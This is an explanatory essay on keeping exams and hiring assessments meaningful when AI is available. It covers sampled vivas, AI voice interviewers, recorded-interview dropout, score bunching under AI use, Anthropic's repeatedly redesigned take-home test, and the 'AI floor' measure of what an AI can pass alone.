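Between secure exams, a university can check coursework by holding short vivas on some of it. Denmark now requires a defence from all of the roughly 9,000 students who write a major paper near the end of one kind of upper-secondary course, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI and integrity of exams* (2026). At half an hour of staff time each, these defences would take about 4,500 hours.

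Holding vivas for a random sample of students takes much less staff time. In a module with 200 students, half-hour vivas for everyone take 100 staff hours, while vivas for a tenth of them take ten. Random selection also treats students more equally than detectors or lecturers' hunches do, because writing style and accent don't affect the chance of being chosen. A student who submits 24 essays over a degree, each with a one-in-ten chance of a viva, has a 92% chance of at least one viva.

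Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty for failing a viva. Suppose a chatbot saves a student 15 hours on an essay, and she has a one-in-ten chance of a viva. If the only penalty is to write the essay again, she loses an hour and a half on average, so cheating still saves her 13.5 hours. The university could sample more essays or make the penalty more severe, for example by adding a supervised exam on the whole module.

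Heavier penalties also make mistakes more serious. If 5% of honest students freeze or explain their own work badly, examiners who question 20 students on a module can expect to doubt about one honest student each time. A second conversation with another examiner a few days later would protect most of these students.

A viva with a sampled tenth of the class can check authorship, but it should not change the mark for quality. If it did, those students would be marked differently from the rest, and fluent speakers would gain from being selected. Lecturers can keep the vivas comparable by asking each student the same three or four questions, such as why they chose a source and what they cut from an earlier draft. A student who studies a chatbot's essay the night before may still pass.

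### When software asks the questions

Employers can now use software to ask thousands of people the same questions in spoken interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that introduced itself as AI, or a choice between the two. Recruiters and the AI agent followed the same interview guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

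Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later, which counts against the possibility that the offer rate was higher simply because recruiters had become more lenient. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

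The gain in structure was small on at least one measure. The AI covered enough of the required topics, with a natural opening and close, in 42% of interviews, compared with 39% for recruiters. Part of the benefit may also have come from separating the interviewer from the judge. Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but in the AI condition they judged interviews they had taken no part in, so a first impression had less chance to shape both the questions and the rating.

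Applicants found the AI less natural than a recruiter but were just as satisfied overall. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Given a choice, 78% chose the AI. The cost savings are less certain, because eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews. The study covered one firm and one kind of job, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm afterwards.

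In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job either to CV screening or to an AI interview that also rated their skills. Recruiters used the results to pick 35 people from each group for a final interview with someone who did not know which group they were in. In the AI group 54% passed, compared with 34% in the CV group. The standard error of that 20-point difference is 12 points, so chance could explain it. The study also cannot show whether AI interviews do better than human ones, because it compared them only with CV screening. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

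### Who drops out, and how software scores the rest

In Aka and colleagues' experiment, only 24% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Those who declined were slightly older and more experienced, but they found new jobs about as often as those who took part, so the interview does not seem to have driven away the best applicants.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found a more worrying pattern with one-way interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. They randomly assigned 3,296 American applicants for programming, web design and content jobs to different next steps. Of those asked only to click a link confirming their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and 40% of those asked to do a recorded one. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than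 men to complete the recorded interview, though equally likely to click the link. Among applicants with a degree, 41% completed the recorded interview when assigned it, and 87% clicked the link when assigned that.

Telling applicants that AI would score the recording made little difference, so the recorded format was probably the main deterrent. In a follow-up experiment, people shown a recorded-interview invitation thought the process was less fair and assumed the employer had invited more competitors. An employer could correct the assumption about competitors by saying how many people it has invited.

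The drop-out rates are hard to compare because the interview stages differed. In the Philippines the AI replaced a call that applicants had to take anyway, and only 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to software. Aka's applicants faced an extra interview of up to 45 minutes for a job that tens of thousands of people wanted.

Avery and colleagues then had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same recordings. The tool gave women, and applicants from underrepresented racial groups, scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did. Recruiters' ratings varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer affected their ratings of the rest. The tool scored only transcripts, so accent and appearance could not affect its scores directly. But it had been trained on human ratings of more than 125,000 interviews and could have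 picked up the raters' preferences about wording.

The AI scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new or senior job a year later. This is encouraging, but getting a job doesn't show that someone does it well. More than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used the platform, so some of the later employers may have relied on the same scoring tool, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Rejected applicants may also want a person to review the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

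Universities could use the same technology for oral exams, as Panos Ipeirotis of New York University has done. This would make reliable orals more affordable, because software can question each candidate on a dozen cases for much less than human examiners would cost. Marking needs more care, because a single model's quirks would affect every case, as a lone human examiner's do, and every student in the class. Lecturers could use several models, but models trained on similar text may share quirks, so a human should also mark a sample.

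### AI on both sides of the interview

An AI interview that applicants take at home is still an unsupervised assessment, however well it standardises the questions. On Avery's platform, applicants had a minute to practise each answer before recording for up to two minutes, and a chatbot can write a script within that practice minute. A tool that scores only the transcript cannot detect that someone is reading aloud. Campion and colleagues cite an experiment by Canagasuriam and Lukacik in which ChatGPT considerably raised people's scores on recorded interviews.

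Live AI interviewers leave less time for this, but software can feed applicants answers within seconds. The company in Aka and colleagues' experiment used a second layer of AI to estimate how likely it was that each applicant had not cheated, and rejected anyone who scored below 70%. Recruiters then removed applicants who had left their video off or whom they saw using other tabs or devices. These checks bring back the problem of wrongful suspicion, and an employer that copies them needs to know how often they exclude honest people who look away to think.

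Putting the AI interviewer in a test centre would be safer. Applicants would all answer comparable questions, an invigilator would check their identity and devices, and the employer would need no interviewers there. But fifteen people cannot all talk aloud in one room, so each would need a booth, and test centres built for silent exams may not have booths.

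## Can an assessment allow AI and still measure the person?

Keeping chatbots out of an assessment requires rooms, invigilators and locked-down computers. Letting everyone use AI avoids much of that expense because using it is no longer cheating, although someone still has to check that the right person is taking the test. Allowing AI can also make a test more valid. If a company's claims handlers work with AI all day, a test without it leaves out part of the job and may reward skills the job no longer needs.

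Employers of software engineers disagree about whether to allow AI in interviews. Of the 24 people who hire engineers in the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, 83% used generative AI at work often or always, but only half let candidates use it in technical interviews. One who allowed it thought it would be "weird to forbid" tools that the company requires on the job. Another, who did not allow it, wanted to see baseline skills first, because people without them "cannot develop good software just using GenAI tools". *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the vendor CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders allowed no AI in interviews and assessments. Testing candidates' use of AI has spread beyond programming, according to *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (The Irish Times, 2026).

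Baseline skills still matter when people use AI. A claims handler who uses it has to notice when it misreads a policy, and a test that AI can pass alone does not show whether she would notice.

### Why scores bunch together

If AI can do most of a task, weak and strong candidates hand in similar work. Suppose applicants' true scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10, where a true score is the average an applicant would get over many versions of the test. Luck adds a standard deviation of 5. The variance is then 100 from ability and 25 from luck, so the reliability is 100 / 125, or .80. If AI raises everyone's scores and shrinks the standard deviation of true scores to 4, while luck stays the same, reliability falls to 16 / 41, or .39.

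The table extends this example. It assumes that a noise-free score would correlate at .50 with job performance in every case. The last column shows how many times longer the test would have to be to bring its reliability back to .80.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Predictive validity | Length needed for a reliability of .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no AI) | .80 | .45 | 1 |
| 6.4 | .62 | .39 | 2.4 |
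| 4 | .39 | .31 | 6.3 |
| 2 | .14 | .19 | 25 |

The second row is roughly what one would expect from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and found that the variance in ability was nearly 60% smaller when people worked with AI than when they worked alone. Luck may also matter more, because the same prompt can give one candidate a good answer and another a poor one.

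Scores bunched near the top in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where students could use AI to write their programs. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports that on two exercises about 99% of them scored 90 or more on the automatic tests. AI may not be the only cause, since there are no figures from earlier years for comparison. At Brown, where the professor had not permitted AI, the inflated midterm scores were also uninformative. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* reports that they correlated at only .06 with scores on the supervised final.

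### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires job applicants to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless it tells them otherwise, according to its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*. One exception is the take-home test for performance engineers, who make software run faster on the company's chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains how he designed the test and why he has had to replace it twice. Candidates receive a program for an imaginary chip and rewrite it to run in as few steps as possible. About 1,000 people completed the test in its first year and a half, and it helped the company hire most of its performance engineers.

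The first version of the test gave candidates four hours and resembled the job. By May 2025, more than half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate within the time limit, though the test could still identify the very best ones.

Hume started the second version at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. He added features to the imaginary chip and removed a part that Claude had already solved. He cut the time to two hours because four-hour tests were causing delays of several weeks. The new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code. It worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score after two hours. The person who set that score had used Claude heavily.

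Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers at Anthropic still add a great deal when they work with AI, and he thought a test should be able to show that. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude's own score. But people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and he feared their best strategy would be to watch Claude work. He then tried a new problem taken from some of his hardest work at the company, but Claude solved that too once he gave it more time to think.

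The third version consists of puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language, inspired by a series of video games. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, while colleagues could still outperform it. Hume regrets losing the realism and varied depth of the original and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". By his account, the engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and these skills are hard to test objectively in two hours. The puzzles probably leave out much of this work, but a score that combines several independent puzzles should depend less on luck.

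The evidence that any version predicted performance is anecdotal. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way round a fault that was blocking a product launch. Hume reports that scores on the puzzles match the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figures. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.5, and these may have solved the puzzles by now. *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by October 2026 another manager at the company had given them up because Claude is better at them. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews* (2026) identifies him as Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on some of the company's main products.

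### What can the AI do alone?

Hume tested each version by letting Claude attempt it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a measurement called the AI floor. This is the chance that someone without the skill passes a question by the best lazy method, such as pasting it into the AI and submitting the reply. The paper's model treats the lazy method like guessing on a multiple-choice test.

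Suppose half the candidates have the skill that a question tests, and the floor is .50. All the skilled candidates pass, and so do half of the others, so a third of those who pass lack the skill. A test with a floor of *c* also needs (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*) times as many questions to be as precise as one with no floor, for people near the questions' level of difficulty. It needs one and a half times as many with a floor of .20, and three times as many with a floor of .50.

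An employer can estimate the floor before any candidate sees the question by running the AI on it repeatedly and marking the replies. An AI that succeeds 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures show only that the floor is probably below 45%. Showing that it is probably below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

Peh and colleagues saved about 700 such runs while designing their own test, and found that many familiar ways of making a task harder did not work against the AI. It noticed when two figures in the materials conflicted, got multi-step calculations right, and corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. Ten of their 16 questions defeated someone who simply pasted in the task, but only three of those ten also defeated more determined copying, such as passing on each new message to the AI, in every condition. Adding six facts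 that made no difference to the human task cut the AI's rate of telltale mistakes on one question from nine in ten to four in ten. An employer would therefore have to repeat the check whenever it changes the question or the model.

Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and an AI assistant marked the runs. They also used simulated candidates in their grading trials. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on who does it, and any employer can try its own questions on a chatbot.

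### Scoring the person's part

Employers that permit AI usually watch how the candidate works with it. Some in the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues ask candidates to share a screen and use AI to fix a bug in existing software or review someone else's code. These employers look at how candidates phrase requests and whether they check the AI's output. This may tell them a good deal, but "seeing how they prompt" is not a rating scale, and only a third of respondents said their organisation had official guidelines for evaluating candidates in light of AI. Just 27% were very or extremely confident that their interviews could distinguish genuine skill from AI-assisted work.

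Romaniuk proposes a more structured method based on tickets, the short descriptions of bugs and new features that a software team works through. The team removes anything confidential from typical tickets and gives the same versions to every candidate in a hiring round. Trained assessors rate whether candidates have the minimum knowledge for the job, how they would approach the tickets, and whether they can make sense of an unfamiliar project. If the job allows AI, so does the assessment, and assessors look at what candidates tell the AI, which errors they catch and how they adapt its output. The process takes 80 to 120 minutes in at most two sessions. It relies heavily on explanation, so it may favour articulate people, as oral exams do.

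The insurance company could give applicants a claim file and an AI-written assessment of the claim that contains planted errors. If it counted only the errors they caught, an applicant who distrusted everything would do well. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend including true but surprising statements and also scoring whether candidates wrongly flag them as errors. The company should first check that a chatbot cannot do the whole exercise. It probably can if applicants can paste the file into it.

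Another approach is to allow AI for the work and then question the candidate without it. In the Bar-Ilan course, each student sat at a locked-down computer in a recorded room and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their own code. An AI examiner asked the questions, and a separate AI grader scored the answers. These scores had standard deviations of 9 to 13, compared with about 2 for the automatic tests, and on the last exercise they correlated at .42 with students' grade averages. They did not correlate with the quality of the code. This suggests that a good program no longer shows that its author understands it, although Sarne and colleagues did not compare the grades with human examiners' marks. On the last exercise, the AI that reviewed the code also wrongly deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that staff had supplied.

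Peh and colleagues also switch the AI off after candidates submit their work, then question them about the work. Candidates who correctly describe what they submitted get credit for understanding it even if the work is wrong, because the mark for the work already reflects the mistake.

### Do the same people come out on top?

A test with AI may rank people differently from a test without it. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people answered questions first alone and then with one of two AI models, and their ability in the two conditions correlated at .34. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the more able of two people working alone will also be more able with AI about 61% of the time. Most participants answered only three questions alone, so this estimate is unreliable. Among those who answered six, the correlation was .64, which raises the figure to 72%.

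People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew did better when working with it, but not when working alone. This supports allowing AI in assessments, because an unaided test would miss a skill that helps people work with AI. That skill also helped more on questions the AI tended to get right, so it may matter more as models improve. But all the questions were multiple-choice, and open-ended tasks could give different results.

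What people ask of the AI may also affect how well they later do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 111 people played an Othello puzzle with an AI assistant and then two similar puzzles without it. The researchers had given the assistant the best next move, so players could do well by asking for it. Players who asked for solutions tended to do worse on the later puzzles, while those who reasoned aloud did better. Weaker players may have asked for solutions more often, so the study does not prove that asking caused the worse results.

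Assisted and unassisted marks agreed much more closely in *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) than in Riedl and Weidmann's data. Students could use AI on course projects whose parts depended on each other, and their project marks correlated at .925 with marks on supervised exams, compared with .671 for separate knowledge checks. Two sets of marks would normally each need a reliability of about .93 to correlate that strongly, and few course marks are that reliable, so .925 probably overstates how well the design works. Still, linked problems may require students to do more of the thinking themselves.

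Universities can combine assessments that allow AI with ones that prohibit it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, concludes that when people practise with AI, a test without AI is needed to show who has learned to work without it. It cites an MIT committee's suggestion that students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits it.

### Unequal tools and unequal practice

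If candidates bring their own AI, some will bring a better one. Low-income students already used AI less in Chirikov's survey, and a paid model once gave a large advantage on verbal tests. The gap between models can be smaller when people do some of the work themselves. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, one of the two models scored 32 percentage points higher than the other when each worked alone, but only about six points higher when a person was involved. On tasks that people hand over completely, the full difference remains. Computing power also matters. On Anthropic's original test, Opus 4.5 cut the program to 1,790 steps in an ordinary session and to 1,579 after two hours in a system that let it use more computing power.

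The simplest remedy is for the employer to supply one tool. Romaniuk recommends a test environment that candidates can use without a subscription, and Peh and colleagues use the same model and model instructions for everyone. This equalises access, but someone who has used that assistant every day for a year will still be quicker with it. A practice session and a few example tasks, sent out a week before, would help the others catch up.

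Whether skill at prompting should count depends on the job. If a new employee could learn it in an afternoon, a test that rewards it favours people who have already had the chance to practise. Rewarding it could also put second-language writers at a disadvantage, even when the job involves little writing, because people who wrote more complex prompts tended to get better answers in Riedl and Weidmann's data. An employer can check for this by comparing how each group of applicants does on the AI-permitted task and on the rest of the assessment.

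Watching candidates use AI can also change how they use it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendations. They benefited less when others could see how much they relied on the AI. One in four of those who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy of 85% no longer did so. An interviewer who watches a candidate's screen may therefore see less skill than the candidate would show at work, particularly if the candidate suspects that using AI will count against her. Telling candidates beforehand exactly what earns marks should reduce this problem. Peh and colleagues go further and fail anyone who doesn't use the AI at all, which seems harsh on a candidate who does the work well without it.

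### The missing predictive evidence

Nobody seems to have shown that scores from an assessment that allows AI predict job performance. Peh and colleagues found no published validation of the commercial coding tests that now include an AI assistant, and their own test has not been compared with supervisors' judgements. Romaniuk suggests checking his method against new employees' work after 90 and 180 days, but this has not been done. The average validity of .33 for work samples comes from studies done before AI assistants, so employers cannot assume it still applies when candidates have one. In Lievens and Dunlop's coaching scenarios, AI help could lower predictive validity or leave it intact.

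An employer could find out by giving every applicant one test with AI and one without, then comparing both scores with supervisors' ratings of the people hired, six months into the job. This would take many hires, because with 100, a test whose true validity is .30 could easily appear to have a validity anywhere from .11 to .47, or anything from worse than an informal interview to better than a structured one. Several employers would therefore have to pool their results and agree on the same tasks and AI model. By the time the ratings came in, the model would probably be out of date. The AI floor could then have changed for every question that depends on the AI making mistakes, though the test without AI would still measure the same thing.
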